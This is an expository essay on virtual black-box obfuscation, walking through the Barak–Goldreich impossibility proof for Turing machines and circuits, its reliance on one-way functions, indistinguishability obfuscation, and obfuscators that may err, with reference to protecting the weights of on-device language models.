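# Virtual black-box obfuscation: why it is impossible in general, and whether that applies to neural networks

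## What would a perfect obfuscator promise?

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it runs as before but its inner workings are unintelligible. Programmers have long done this informally, by renaming variables and tangling the logic, and other programmers have usually managed to untangle the result. Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, gives the copy protection on DVDs as an example of a scheme that was broken. Cryptographers want a much stronger guarantee, that someone who has the obfuscated code can learn nothing from it beyond what they could learn by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. They call this ideal virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation. In 2001 Barak, Goldreich and colleagues defined it precisely in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* and proved that no obfuscator can achieve it for every program.

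A company could use such a box to protect a language model it has trained. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that developers increasingly run these models on users' devices, to cut delays and keep user data local. The device's owner can inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training), the memory and the intermediate results, none of which a cloud service would expose. Most existing schemes for disguising weights are heuristic, and Zhou and colleagues used a single method of attack to extract close working copies of models protected by several recently published schemes.

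In *SLIP-SEC*, Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) call cryptographic obfuscation the "theoretically obvious approach" to this problem but set it aside as far too slow. They cite an estimate for a function that only checks whether 32 bits are all 1. Obfuscating it takes 23.5 minutes, and the resulting program fills 11.6 gigabytes and takes 77 seconds per run. Better engineering may make obfuscation faster, but the 2001 theorem is an obstacle however much time the obfuscator has.

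Long before language models, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman imagined a "one-way compiler" that would turn a readable program into an incomprehensible one, in the paper that proposed public-key encryption. Such a compiler could turn private-key encryption, in which the same secret key encrypts and decrypts a message, into public-key encryption. The key's owner would put the key inside an encryption program, obfuscate the program and publish it. Anyone could then encrypt messages, but only the owner could decrypt them. A more direct use is protecting software. In an example from Barak et al. (2001), Alice has found a fast way to factor integers and wants to sell Bob a program that uses it to break one particular cryptosystem, without revealing the factoring method.

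### Circuits, efficient algorithms and queries

The 2001 definition has one version for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a general program, and another for circuits. The circuit version matters more here. A circuit is a program with a fixed input length, written as a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and its size is the number of gates. The 32-bit function above needs only 31 two-input AND gates. A neural network with a fixed input length and finite-precision numbers is also a circuit, so a theorem about circuits is relevant to neural networks.

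An algorithm is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length $n$. It may make random choices. Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by the school method is efficient because it takes about $n^2$ steps, but trying every $n$-bit key takes up to $2^n$ steps, which is not efficient. At $n = 128$, $n^2$ is 16,384 and $2^n$ is about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$.

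A probability is negligible if, as $n$ grows, it eventually falls below $1/p(n)$ for every polynomial $p$. The chance of guessing an $n$-bit key on the first try is $2^{-n}$, which is negligible. A chance of $1/n^{10}$ is not negligible, because an efficient attacker could try $n^{10}$ times.

Query access (also "oracle access") to a program means being able to submit inputs and see the outputs, without seeing the code. Someone who types prompts into a hosted chatbot has query access to the model. Someone who downloads the weights can also run the model on any prompt, and can inspect its internals as well. The central question about obfuscation is how much more a person can learn or do with that extra access.

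A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. The textbook example is multiplying two large primes, since recovering the primes from the product is hard. Nobody has proved that any function is one-way (benwr 2026, *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*), so people trust the candidates because attacks on them have failed so far. AI systems have now begun to find new attacks, but Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, judges that the mathematical foundations are holding. The latest published findings concern certain structured lattice problems, which underlie newer encryption schemes, and exploiting these findings would take an astronomically large quantum computer. Goldwasser has a stake in the answer, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the technical point is specific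 enough for others to check.

A pseudorandom function is an efficiently computable function with a secret key. Someone who can only query it cannot tell it from a function whose every output came from coin tosses, even if they choose each query based on earlier answers. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, showed how to build such functions from one-way functions. They compared the result to random access to an enormous pad of recorded coin flips. For a 128-bit version the pad would have $2^{128}$ entries, yet anyone who knows the short key can compute any entry. Pseudorandom functions are therefore an extreme case of the gap between code and queries, because a program with the key written plainly inside it reveals everything, while its outputs reveal almost nothing.

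### The three conditions

An obfuscator $O$ takes a circuit $C$ and produces another circuit, $O(C)$. It may toss coins, so the same $C$ can come out differently each time. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in the full version of *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, set three conditions:

1. $O(C)$ computes the same function as $C$, on every input.
2. $O(C)$ is at most polynomially larger than $C$. One polynomial has to serve for all circuits.
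3. $O(C)$ is a virtual black box.

A procedure that returns every circuit unchanged satisfies the first two requirements, so only the third provides security. The size limit still matters because, without it, an obfuscator could replace the circuit with a complete table of its outputs, which reveals only what someone could learn by querying the circuit on every input. That table takes half a gigabyte for a function from 32 bits to one bit, but for 128-bit inputs it would not fit in all the storage on Earth.

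The third condition reads as follows. For every efficient attacker $A$ there exist an efficient simulator $S$ and a negligible function $\alpha$ such that, for every circuit $C$,

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] - \Pr[S^{C}(1^{|C|}) = 1]\bigr| \le \alpha(|C|).$$

In the first probability, $O(C)$ is the obfuscated code, and $A(O(C))$ is the single bit the attacker outputs after studying it, with 1 meaning "yes". This term is the chance that the attacker answers yes, over the coin tosses of both $O$ and $A$.

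In the second probability, the simulator $S$ replaces the attacker. The superscript in $S^{C}$ means that $S$ can query $C$ but cannot see any code. Its only other input is $1^{|C|}$, a string of ones whose length is the size of the circuit. This gives $S$ the circuit's size and lets it run in time polynomial in that size, since "efficient" means polynomial in the length of the input. The vertical bars give the gap between the two probabilities, and the right-hand side limits that gap to a negligible amount. The condition therefore means that an efficient simulator can use queries to get any yes-or-no answer that an efficient attacker can get from the code, with almost the same probability.

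The order of "for every" and "there exist" matters. The simulator may depend on the attacker, but the same simulator must work for every circuit. If each circuit could have its own simulator, the right answer could be built into it, and any obfuscator would satisfy the condition.

Suppose $C$ is a password checker that outputs 1 on a single secret 128-bit password and 0 on everything else. If the obfuscated code reveals the password, an attacker can read it and output its first bit, which is 1 for half of all possible passwords and 0 for the other half. The simulator can only submit guesses and will almost certainly see only zeros, so it outputs 1 with practically the same probability for both halves. That probability can't be negligibly close to both 1 and 0, so an obfuscator that leaks this bit violates the condition.

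The condition also allows some leaks. In an example of Barak's, a program outputs its author's credit card number on input 0, so every obfuscated version must do so too. This is allowed because the simulator can also submit 0. But if the number appears only in a comment, which doesn't affect the outputs, the obfuscated version must not reveal it.

### Four strengths of the same idea

"Anything an attacker can compute from the code" leaves open what counts as computing something. Barak and colleagues distinguish four readings, from the most demanding to the least:

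- Indistinguishable output. The attacker may output anything at all, and the simulator must produce output that no efficient test can tell apart from it.
- Satisfying a relation. The attacker tries to output something that stands in a given relation to the original program, such as "a program that behaves like it". Many outputs may qualify. The simulator must succeed about as often.
- Computing a function. Here each program has exactly one right answer, for instance the secret key stored in it.
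- Deciding a predicate. The answer is a single bit, such as whether the first bit of the key is 1.

The formula above expresses the predicate version.

The versions about indistinguishable output and relations are impossible because an attacker can simply output the obfuscated program it received. We can test that output by running it and the original program on many random inputs. They will always agree, because the obfuscator preserved the function. The simulator would have to pass the same test with a program it wrote from queries alone. Suppose $C$ computes a pseudorandom function on 128-bit inputs and the simulator makes a million queries. A fresh random input is almost certainly not among them, and the simulator can't distinguish the correct output on an unqueried input from random bits, so whatever program it writes will be wrong on nearly every input.

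This failure is less serious than it sounds, because the attack yields only a working program, which the seller wanted the buyer to have. But it does show a limit that would matter to a model's owner. Even a perfect obfuscator would hide only how the model works, and the buyer could still pass on copies of the obfuscated file. Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation*, treats preventing copying as the one major thing that obfuscation could not do.

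An attacker can't succeed by copying the obfuscated program when the question has only one right answer. For example, the copy doesn't answer "What was the original source code?" because the obfuscated program is a different text. Copying therefore doesn't rule out the function and predicate versions, and showing that they are impossible takes a proof. Barak and colleagues chose to rule out the predicate version because it is the weakest. An obfuscator that met any of the stronger versions would also meet this one, so if no obfuscator can hide even one well-chosen bit, all four versions are impossible.

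Barak and colleagues chose a weak definition to make their impossibility result stronger, and they say it is too weak for many of the uses people had hoped for. For example, someone forging a digital signature needs a valid signature on some new document, and many different strings would do. Forging therefore means finding any string that satisfies a relation, not learning one yes-or-no fact. An obfuscated signing program could protect every yes-or-no fact as the definition requires and still help its holder forge signatures.

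Later writers use "virtual black box" for different versions of the definition. Barak's 2016 survey uses indistinguishable output, the most demanding of the four. Block (2026), in the lecture slides *CS 594*, introduces VBB as the strongest possible definition but then gives the one-bit formula, which is the least demanding. The theorem covers both versions, but the difference can mislead a reader who wants to know what a positive result would guarantee.

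### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker guarantee, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). If two circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$ have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient attacker can tell $O(C_1)$ from $O(C_2)$ with more than a negligible advantage. For example, "(a AND b) OR (a AND c)" computes the same function as "a AND (b OR c)", so once the shorter circuit is padded with an idle gate, the two obfuscations must look alike. VBB security implies iO because the simulator gets the same answers and the same string of ones for both circuits, so the attacker's behaviour on their obfuscations can differ only negligibly. It is much less clear whether iO protects any particular secret. Barak observes that to conclude that it protects a key inside a program, one seems to need an equivalent program that does not leak the key, and anyone who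 had that program could have used it in the first place. The great attraction of iO is that the 2001 proof does not rule it out. Researchers now know how to build it under reasonable assumptions, although Buterin describes the running times as "galactic".

### Functions that queries already give away

Green (2014), in *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software*, points out that a person can efficiently work out some entire programs by sending them inputs and looking at the results. These programs are awkward for any definition of obfuscation because it is unclear what obfuscating them would mean.

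Under the VBB definition, functions that can be fully learned from a few queries are trivial to obfuscate. Suppose a function takes 100 input bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret subset are 1. A hundred queries reveal the subset, because querying the input with a single 1 in a given position shows whether that position belongs to the subset. The obfuscator can make these queries to the circuit it receives, work out the subset, and output a fresh program written in some standard form. A simulator can make the same queries, write the same program, and run the attacker on it. The gap between the two probabilities is then zero, and since the simulator reproduces the attacker's entire output, even the most demanding of the four versions of the definition holds.

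Barak and colleagues state the general rule that a class of functions is trivially obfuscatable if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in it exactly from queries. The learner's output serves as the obfuscation. The new program reveals the subset, and it satisfies the definition only because anyone with query access could have found the subset anyway.

This rule applies to parts of neural networks. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and Jain and colleagues point out that someone who sees enough of the layer's inputs and outputs can solve linear equations for those weights. A perfect obfuscator therefore exists for a single linear layer, but it is worthless to the owner. Whole networks, which have many layers with nonlinear steps in between, are much harder to learn exactly, so obfuscation could protect something only in whole networks.

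The rule also narrows the search for a counterexample. A function that no obfuscator can protect must be hard to learn from efficient queries. That isn't enough, because the password checker is just as hard to learn and cryptographers have found ways to obfuscate it under suitable assumptions. An impossibility proof needs a function whose secret can be recovered from any program that computes it, but not from queries alone.

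## Why can no obfuscator keep that promise for every program?

Barak and colleagues build such a function in stages. They start with two separate programs, where the idea is easiest to see, and then combine them into one. This proves that no obfuscator can keep the promise for every Turing machine. Extending the proof to circuits requires another idea, which takes most of the work.

### Two programs

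Choose two secret strings at random, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, each $k$ bits long. Program $C$ outputs $\beta$ if its input is $\alpha$, and $k$ zeros on every other input:

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } x = \alpha \\ 0^k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Program $D$ takes the text of another program $P$ as input. It runs $P$ on $\alpha$ and outputs 1 if the result is $\beta$ and 0 otherwise.

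$C$ closely resembles the password checker, which cryptographers can obfuscate under suitable assumptions. The problem comes from giving out $D$ along with $C$.

Take $k = 3$, $\alpha = 101$ and $\beta = 110$. Then $C$ outputs 110 on input 101, and 000 on the other seven inputs. $D$ runs whatever program it receives on 101 and checks whether the result is 110. Suppose someone obfuscates both programs and gives $O(C)$ and $O(D)$ to an attacker who doesn't know either secret. The attacker runs $O(D)$ with the text of $O(C)$ as its input. Since $O(D)$ computes the same function as $D$, it checks whether $O(C)$ maps 101 to 110. $O(C)$ does, because it computes the same function as $C$, so the attacker gets a 1 without having to understand either program.

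That 1 is informative because other programs would have produced a 0. Let $Z$ be a program that outputs 000 on every input. If the attacker receives $O(Z)$ instead of $O(C)$, then $O(D)$ outputs 0, since $Z$ maps 101 to 000. The attacker can therefore tell $C$ from $Z$ unless $\beta$ is all zeros, in which case the two programs compute the same function. This happens with probability $1/8$ in the toy case and $2^{-k}$ in general.

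A simulator has to tell $C$ from $Z$ using queries alone, which it can do when the secrets are 3 bits long. It submits all eight strings to $C$ and sees 110 come back once. It could also submit to $D$ a program that outputs 110 on every input, which tests one guess for $\beta$ against every possible $\alpha$ at once. Eight such programs, one for each guess, are enough to find $\beta$. The simulator can then find $\alpha$ with three more queries to $D$, each using a program that outputs $\beta$ on only half of the remaining candidates for $\alpha$ to learn which half contains it.

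With $k = 128$ neither strategy is feasible. A query to $C$ returns something other than zeros only if it is exactly $\alpha$, which has probability $2^{-128}$. A query to $D$ returns 1 only if the submitted program maps $\alpha$ to $\beta$. However the simulator writes that program, the chance that its output on $\alpha$ equals a randomly chosen $\beta$ is again $2^{-128}$. Until a query succeeds, the simulator gets only zeros and can only keep guessing. If it makes $2^{40}$ queries, about a trillion, the chance that any succeeds is at most $2^{40} \times 2^{-128} = 2^{-88}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-27}$.

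If none succeeds, the simulator has seen exactly the same answers as it would have seen with $Z$ in place of $C$. For a simulator that makes $q$ queries, averaging over the random choice of the secrets, this gives

$$\bigl|\Pr[S^{C,D} = 1] - \Pr[S^{Z,D} = 1]\bigr| \le \frac{q}{2^k}.$$

The attacker outputs 1 with probability 1 when it has $O(C)$ and with probability $2^{-k}$ when it has $O(Z)$. A simulator outputs 1 with almost the same probability in both cases, so it can't be negligibly close to the attacker in both. Therefore, no obfuscator can guarantee VBB security when the same attacker holds two obfuscated programs.

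Barak and colleagues also mention a slightly weaker definition, which requires only that attackers be no better than simulators at telling two programs apart. Telling $C$ from $Z$ is such a task, so the argument rules out that definition too.

As described, $D$ can't exist for general programs, because the program it receives might run forever on $\alpha$, and no algorithm can always detect this. $D$ therefore has to stop the program after a fixed number of steps, chosen large enough for $O(C)$ to finish. Such a number exists because, for Turing machines, the second condition on obfuscators limits running time as well as size. Barak and colleagues let $C$ take 10 steps per input bit, which is 1,280 steps for $k = 128$. If the obfuscator at most squares the running time, $O(C)$ finishes within $1{,}280^2$ steps, or about 1.6 million. Whoever writes $D$ can set this limit in advance because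 the same polynomial must bound the running time for all programs.

### Joining them into one program

The definition of VBB security is about an attacker who holds one obfuscated program, so an obfuscator might still meet it while failing on pairs. To close this gap, Barak and colleagues put $C$ and $D$ into a single program $F$ with one extra input bit. If the extra bit is 0, $F$ behaves like $C$, and if it is 1, $F$ behaves like $D$:

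$$F(0, x) = C(x), \qquad F(1, x) = D(x).$$

Queries to $F$ give a simulator the same information as queries to $C$ and $D$, so they are just as useless to it. An attacker who holds $O(F)$ can fix the extra bit to get one program that behaves like $C$ and another that behaves like $D$, then run the second on the text of the first. Joining $Z$ and $D$ in the same way gives the comparison program, and the probabilities are the same as before. Therefore, no VBB obfuscator exists for Turing machines, and the proof so far has used no unproved assumption.

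*Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Block, 2026) gives a more compact version with a third random secret, $\gamma$. A single program $P$ outputs $\beta$ on input $\alpha$, outputs $\gamma$ if its input is the text of any program that maps $\alpha$ to $\beta$, and returns an error symbol otherwise. Every obfuscated version of $P$ also maps $\alpha$ to $\beta$, so anyone who runs it on its own text gets $\gamma$. A simulator's query can now succeed by being either $\alpha$ or a program that maps $\alpha$ to $\beta$, so the bound on the simulator's chance of success doubles to $2q/2^k$, which is $2^{-87}$ for $2^{40}$ queries and 128-bit secrets. Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide whether programs halt also relies on running a program on its own text.

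### The difficulty with circuits

A Turing machine accepts inputs of any length, but a circuit has a fixed number of input wires. To run a circuit version of $D$ on an obfuscated circuit, the attacker has to fit a complete description of that circuit into $D$'s input.

This is manageable as long as $C$ and $D$ are separate. The obfuscator can enlarge $C$ only polynomially, so the designer calculates the maximum size of $O(C)$ and gives $D$ enough input wires to hold it. This makes $D$ much bigger than $C$, but that doesn't matter because $D$ never has to be used as an input.

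Joining the two circuits breaks this attack. Suppose $D$ accepts a description of up to a million bits. The joined circuit $F$ then has more than a million input wires, and so does $O(F)$, since it computes the same function. A description of $O(F)$ therefore takes more than a million bits. When the attacker fixes the extra bit to get the $C$ half, the resulting circuit is still about as large as $O(F)$, so its description is too long for $D$. Doubling the input size of $D$ doesn't help, because it makes $F$ larger too. In the original $F$, the circuit for $C$ was a small separate piece that the attacker could have cut out, but the obfuscator can mix it in with the rest of the circuit.

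The impossibility proof for Turing machines doesn't automatically extend to circuits. Barak and colleagues show that an obfuscator for Turing machines could be turned into one for circuits, so impossibility is harder to prove for circuits. The Turing machine result alone left open whether every program with a fixed input length could be protected.

### Running the circuit one gate at a time

To fix this, the new construction has the attacker evaluate the circuit one gate at a time, using $D$ for each gate, instead of feeding the whole circuit to $D$. The input $\alpha$ stays encrypted throughout.

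The encryption uses a secret key $K$, which is built into $D$, and a pseudorandom function $f_K$ with a one-bit output. To encrypt a bit $b$, choose a random string $r$ and output

$$\bigl(r,\; f_K(r) \oplus b\bigr),$$

where $\oplus$ (exclusive or, XOR) flips $b$ if $f_K(r)$ is 1 and leaves it alone if $f_K(r)$ is 0. Anyone who knows $K$ can recompute $f_K(r)$ and undo the flip. To everyone else $f_K(r)$ looks like a coin toss, so the encrypted bit could be either 0 or 1. Each encryption uses a fresh $r$, which means that two encryptions of the same bit look unrelated. This is the point where the proof begins to depend on one-way functions, since pseudorandom functions come from them.

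The new $D$ does three things:

- Encrypting $\alpha$. Given a position $i$, it returns an encryption of the $i$-th bit of $\alpha$.
- Combining bits. Given two encrypted bits and a type of gate, it decrypts both bits, applies the gate, and returns a fresh encryption of the result.
- Checking for $\beta$. Given $k$ encrypted bits, it decrypts them. If they spell $\beta$, it returns $\alpha$ without any encryption, and otherwise it returns zeros.

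An attacker who holds $O(F)$ splits it into halves as before. The $C$ half is a circuit, and however confusing the whole is, the attacker can see each gate and where its wires go. The attacker uses the $D$ half to get encryptions of the $k$ bits of $\alpha$. Then, for each gate of the $C$ half in order, the attacker submits the encrypted values on its two input wires to the $D$ half and gets back the encrypted value on its output wire. At the end the attacker has an encryption of $\beta$, the circuit's output on $\alpha$. The attacker submits this to the $D$ half, which checks it and returns $\alpha$.

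If the $C$ half has $s$ gates, the attack takes $k + s + 1$ queries: $k$ for the encrypted bits, one for each gate, and one for the check. With $k = 128$ and a million gates, that is 1,000,129 queries. Each query contains at most $k$ encrypted bits, so it fits into $D$'s input however large the obfuscated circuit is. Since each query requires running $O(F)$ once, the total time is roughly the square of the time one run takes.

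In the 3-bit example, $\alpha = 101$ and $\beta = 110$, and three gates are enough to compute $C$. The first gate outputs 1 if the first input bit is 1 and the second is 0. The second gate ANDs this result with the third input bit, so it outputs 1 only on 101, and the circuit uses that value as both its first and second output bits. The third gate XORs a value with itself to produce the third output bit, which must always be 0. The attack takes $3 + 3 + 1 = 7$ queries.

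| Query | The attacker submits | $D$ returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | position 1 | an encryption of 1 |
| 2 | position 2 | an encryption of 0 |
| 3 | position 3 | an encryption of 1 |
| 4 | answers 1 and 2, with the gate "first and not second" | an encryption of 1 |
| 5 | answers 4 and 3, with an AND gate | an encryption of 1 |
| 6 | answer 5 twice, with an XOR gate | an encryption of 0 |
| 7 | answers 5, 5 and 6, for checking | 101 |

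The attacker can't read any of the first six answers. An obfuscated version of the circuit would have more gates, so the attacker would make correspondingly more queries.

Once the attacker has $\alpha$, it can identify the program by running the $C$ half once on $\alpha$. If that half is $C$, the output is $\beta$, which is nonzero except with probability $2^{-k}$. If it is $Z$, the attacker always ends up with zeros. In the version of the proof that Barak and colleagues published in 2001, the check returns 1 instead of $\alpha$. The 1 is enough to tell $C$ from $Z$, but the later version needs $\alpha$ to prove a stronger theorem.

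### Why queries still reveal nothing

This $D$ answers far more queries than the original, and it is not obvious that it keeps $\alpha$ secret. A simulator can query $D$ just as the attacker does, so it can collect encryptions of all the bits of $\alpha$ and evaluate any circuit it has on them, gate by gate. But it has no circuit that maps $\alpha$ to $\beta$. It has only black-box access to $C$, and $C$ returns $\beta$ only if the query is $\alpha$ itself, which the simulator has only in encrypted form.

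Barak and colleagues show that no efficient simulator can find $\alpha$ any other way. They change the answers the simulator receives step by step until none of them depends on $\alpha$, and show that each step changes the simulator's chance of success by at most a negligible amount.

1. Use true coin tosses. The encryptions need random strings, but the definition is about deterministic circuits, so $D$ computes its "random" strings by applying a second pseudorandom function to each query. Replacing these strings with real coin tosses makes no noticeable difference. If it did, the simulator would be a way to tell a pseudorandom function from a random one.
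2. Switch off the check. None of the other answers depends on $\beta$, so any $k$ encrypted bits that the simulator submits have only a $2^{-k}$ chance of spelling it. The simulator can in fact produce encryptions of any string it chooses, since the XOR of a bit with itself is 0 and the opposite gate gives 1. It would still have to guess all of $\beta$.
3. Replace every answer about a gate with an encryption of 0. The simulator receives only encrypted bits from these queries, so noticing the change would mean telling an encryption of 1 from an encryption of 0.
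4. Replace the encryptions of the bits of $\alpha$ with encryptions of 0, for the same reason.

After the last step, $\alpha$ no longer appears anywhere, so the simulator can find it only by guessing, with probability $2^{-k}$. Each of the polynomially many replacements has a negligible effect, and so does the whole sequence. The simulator's chance of finding $\alpha$ from the real $D$ is therefore negligible. Without $\alpha$, it gets only zeros from $C$, so it can't tell $C$ from $Z$.

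The third step requires more than ordinary secrecy, because $D$ decrypts whatever the simulator submits, including encrypted bits that the simulator has altered or made up. The encryption has to stay secure even against someone who was earlier able to have messages of their choice decrypted. The scheme above has this property. Barak and colleagues replace the answers starting from the last one, so at each stage they need real decryption only for queries that came before the encrypted bit in question.

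Block's version for circuits is shorter because it uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted bits without the key. The circuit outputs an encryption of $\alpha$ on input 0, $\beta$ on input $\alpha$, and $\gamma$ on any encryption of $\beta$. The attacker can then evaluate the gates without help and has to run the obfuscated circuit only twice. This approach wasn't available in 2001, since, as Barak recounts, the first plausibly secure scheme of this kind came from Craig Gentry in 2009. Putting the key inside $D$ and letting $D$ combine the bits avoids the need for fully homomorphic encryption and requires only one-way functions.

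### Removing the assumption

The argument so far shows that circuit obfuscators cannot exist if one-way functions do. Proving that one-way functions exist would settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics and doesn't expect AI to settle it soon. A new algorithm from October 2026 solves logic puzzles such as 3-SAT faster than many researchers had thought possible. But its running time, given in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as about $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ for $n$ variables, still grows faster than any polynomial, so one-way functions may well exist.

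For obfuscators that run in polynomial time, Barak and colleagues don't need the assumption at all, because such an obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function. Let $C_{\alpha,b}$ be the circuit that outputs a single bit $b$ on input $\alpha$ and 0 everywhere else. Define

$$f(\alpha, b, r) = O(C_{\alpha,b};\, r),$$

which is the obfuscated circuit that results when the obfuscator's coin tosses come out as $r$. This function is easy to compute, because the obfuscator is efficient.

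Inverting $f$ means starting from the obfuscated circuit and finding values of $\alpha$, $b$ and $r$ that produce it. Doing so reveals $b$, because the circuit outputs 1 somewhere if $b = 1$ and nowhere if $b = 0$. With only query access, nobody can guess a random $b$ with a chance noticeably better than one half, because every input except $\alpha$ gives 0 in both cases. Under VBB security, an efficient attacker who holds the code can do only negligibly better than with query access. So no efficient attacker can invert $f$, and $f$ is a one-way function.

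An efficient VBB obfuscator for all circuits would therefore imply that one-way functions exist, but if they exist, there is no such obfuscator. So such an obfuscator is impossible whether or not one-way functions exist. The proof needs to assume that they exist only to rule out obfuscators that take longer than polynomial time.

The same step fails for indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Block points out that if P equals NP, in which case one-way functions don't exist, iO is easy to achieve. The obfuscator outputs the smallest circuit that computes the same function as its input, or the first in alphabetical order if there are several. Two circuits of equal size that compute the same function then have identical obfuscations, which satisfies iO. So iO alone does not produce one-way functions.

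### Recovering the whole source code

Telling $C$ from $Z$ reveals a single yes-or-no fact, which is enough to contradict the definition. Barak and colleagues show that the attacker can recover everything if the program has a third part. This part outputs zeros on every input except $\alpha$, where it outputs the complete description of $D$ and another random secret $\gamma$.

As before, the attacker first uses the $D$ part to work through the $C$ part gate by gate and get $\alpha$. The attacker then runs the $C$ part on $\alpha$ to get $\beta$, and the third part on $\alpha$ to get $\gamma$ and the description of $D$. The attacker now has everything that went into the original program and can write it out exactly as it was before obfuscation.

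The resulting programs are called an unobfuscatable family. Anyone can efficiently generate a random member. An efficient algorithm can recover a member's source code from any circuit that computes the same function. But no efficient algorithm with only query access to the member can tell $\gamma$ from a fresh random string, let alone find the source code.

Many different programs can compute the same function, but the family contains only one program for each function. Within the family, the function therefore determines the source code, which is why the attack can recover it. If a programmer added comments or idle gates to a member, the attack would recover the original member without the additions. The theorem leaves open whether an obfuscator could hide those additions.

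The attack works on any equivalent program, so it also defeats obfuscators that are far more powerful than the definition allows, and ones that promise far less than it requires.

The impossibility holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time, because the proof only requires the obfuscated program to compute the right function and not be too large. An obfuscator could know $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, recognize that its input belongs to the family, and search indefinitely for a safe way to write it. It would find none, because the attack works on every circuit that computes that function. The obfuscator also can't add a rule that blocks the attacker's queries, since the program would then compute a different function. The size limit is necessary because the attack needs a query for every gate, so it would stop being efficient if the obfuscator could make the circuit exponentially large.

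Barak and colleagues also rule out obfuscators that work for only a non-negligible fraction of the programs in the family. For example, no obfuscator can succeed on even a $1/k^3$ fraction of them, which is about one in two million at $k = 128$.

Finally, the obfuscator fails even if it knows in advance that the only secret it has to hide is the first bit of $\gamma$, and that the only attacker is the algorithm described above, whose every step is public.

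Barak and colleagues extend the theorem to obfuscated programs that occasionally make mistakes, and, under standard assumptions, to circuits of very small depth.

### Using code as an input

Barak and colleagues write that all of their impossibility proofs rest on one difference between code and query access. A program is a short description of a function that other programs can take as input, and query access provides no such description. After a trillion queries to $C$, a simulator has a list of a trillion inputs whose answers are almost certainly all zero, and that list isn't a program that maps $\alpha$ to $\beta$.

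The attacker passes the gates of the $C$ half to the $D$ half in order, without working out what the $C$ half does or how the obfuscator disguised it. Making the code harder to understand therefore doesn't prevent the attack. Barak and colleagues also show that the proof fails in certain idealized settings, where obfuscators do exist.

The proof also depends on $D$, which contains a mechanism that exists only to reveal $\alpha$ to someone who can produce an encryption of $\beta$. Ordinary software seems to have no reason to include such a mechanism. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and add that this is usual for impossibility results, but they still conclude that the virtual black-box approach to general-purpose obfuscators is "inherently flawed". This conclusion is fair for an obfuscator that must work on every program, since one family of exceptions refutes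 the promise. They leave open whether an obfuscator could protect a narrower class of programs that still includes useful ones.

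## Does it help if the obfuscated program may make mistakes?

The proof so far requires the obfuscated program to compute exactly the same function as the original, but owners of neural networks rarely insist on that. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16. Distillation trains a new, usually smaller network to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Even ordinary rounding can make the same network give slightly different results on two kinds of chip. People already use these approximations, so an owner would probably accept an obfuscator that made one answer in a thousand wrong if it hid the weights.

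Letting the obfuscated program make random errors that differ from one obfuscation to the next doesn't help much. Letting it make errors on a fixed set of inputs looked more promising, and researchers took more than a decade to rule out this kind of obfuscator.

### Errors that differ each time

Barak and colleagues had to decide what "approximately the same function" should mean. Agreement on nearly all inputs is too loose. Consider a program that checks digital signatures. Nobody without the signing key can efficiently find an input that it accepts, so a program that rejects everything would count as a very close approximation, although it is useless. They therefore require the obfuscated program to be reliable on each input separately:

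$$\Pr[O(C)(x) = C(x)] \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

The probability is over the obfuscator's coin tosses, so for any input chosen before the obfuscator runs, the obfuscated program gives a wrong answer with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The program that rejects everything fails this test because it is wrong on every valid signature with probability 1.

This definition is stricter than it may look. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, then for any distribution of inputs, at least 99% of the obfuscated programs are right on at least 99% of inputs. The definition also doesn't describe quantization very well. Rounding the same weights in the same way always produces the same program, so the probability that the quantized network gets a given input wrong is either 0 or 1.

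Even these scattered errors are enough to defeat the original attack. The attacker works through the $C$ part gate by gate, and $D$ derives the randomness for each encryption from the query it receives. The encrypted bits in a late query therefore depend on the earlier gates, so a different circuit for $C$ leads to different queries.

An obfuscator can exploit this by running the attack itself, since the attack is public. It picks at random one of the exponentially many circuits that compute $C$, runs the attack on it, and changes $D$'s answer to one of the late queries. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ circuits to choose from and each leads to a different late query. Then the obfuscator corrupts any particular input with probability at most $2^{-100}$, which easily satisfies the definition, but the attack fails every time.

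### Making the queries unpredictable

Barak and colleagues fix this by making the attacker's queries random. If every encrypted bit the attacker submits is a fresh random encryption, the query depends on the circuit only through the two hidden bits and the type of gate. There are 4 possible pairs of bits. A two-input gate's truth table has four entries, each 0 or 1, so there are $2^4 = 16$ types of gate and $4 \times 16 = 64$ kinds of query.

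For each kind, a random query gets a wrong answer with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The obfuscator can still choose a circuit that needs the kind of query on which this particular copy of $D$ does worst, but the error rate for the worst of 64 kinds is at most the sum of all 64, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most $64\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$ and a million gates, the probability that any of these queries fails is at most

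$$10^6 \times 64 \times 10^{-9} = 0.064.$$

With 128-bit secrets, the final check and the queries that fetch the encrypted bits of $\alpha$ add only about $10^{-7}$ to the chance of failure, so the attack still succeeds at least 93% of the time.

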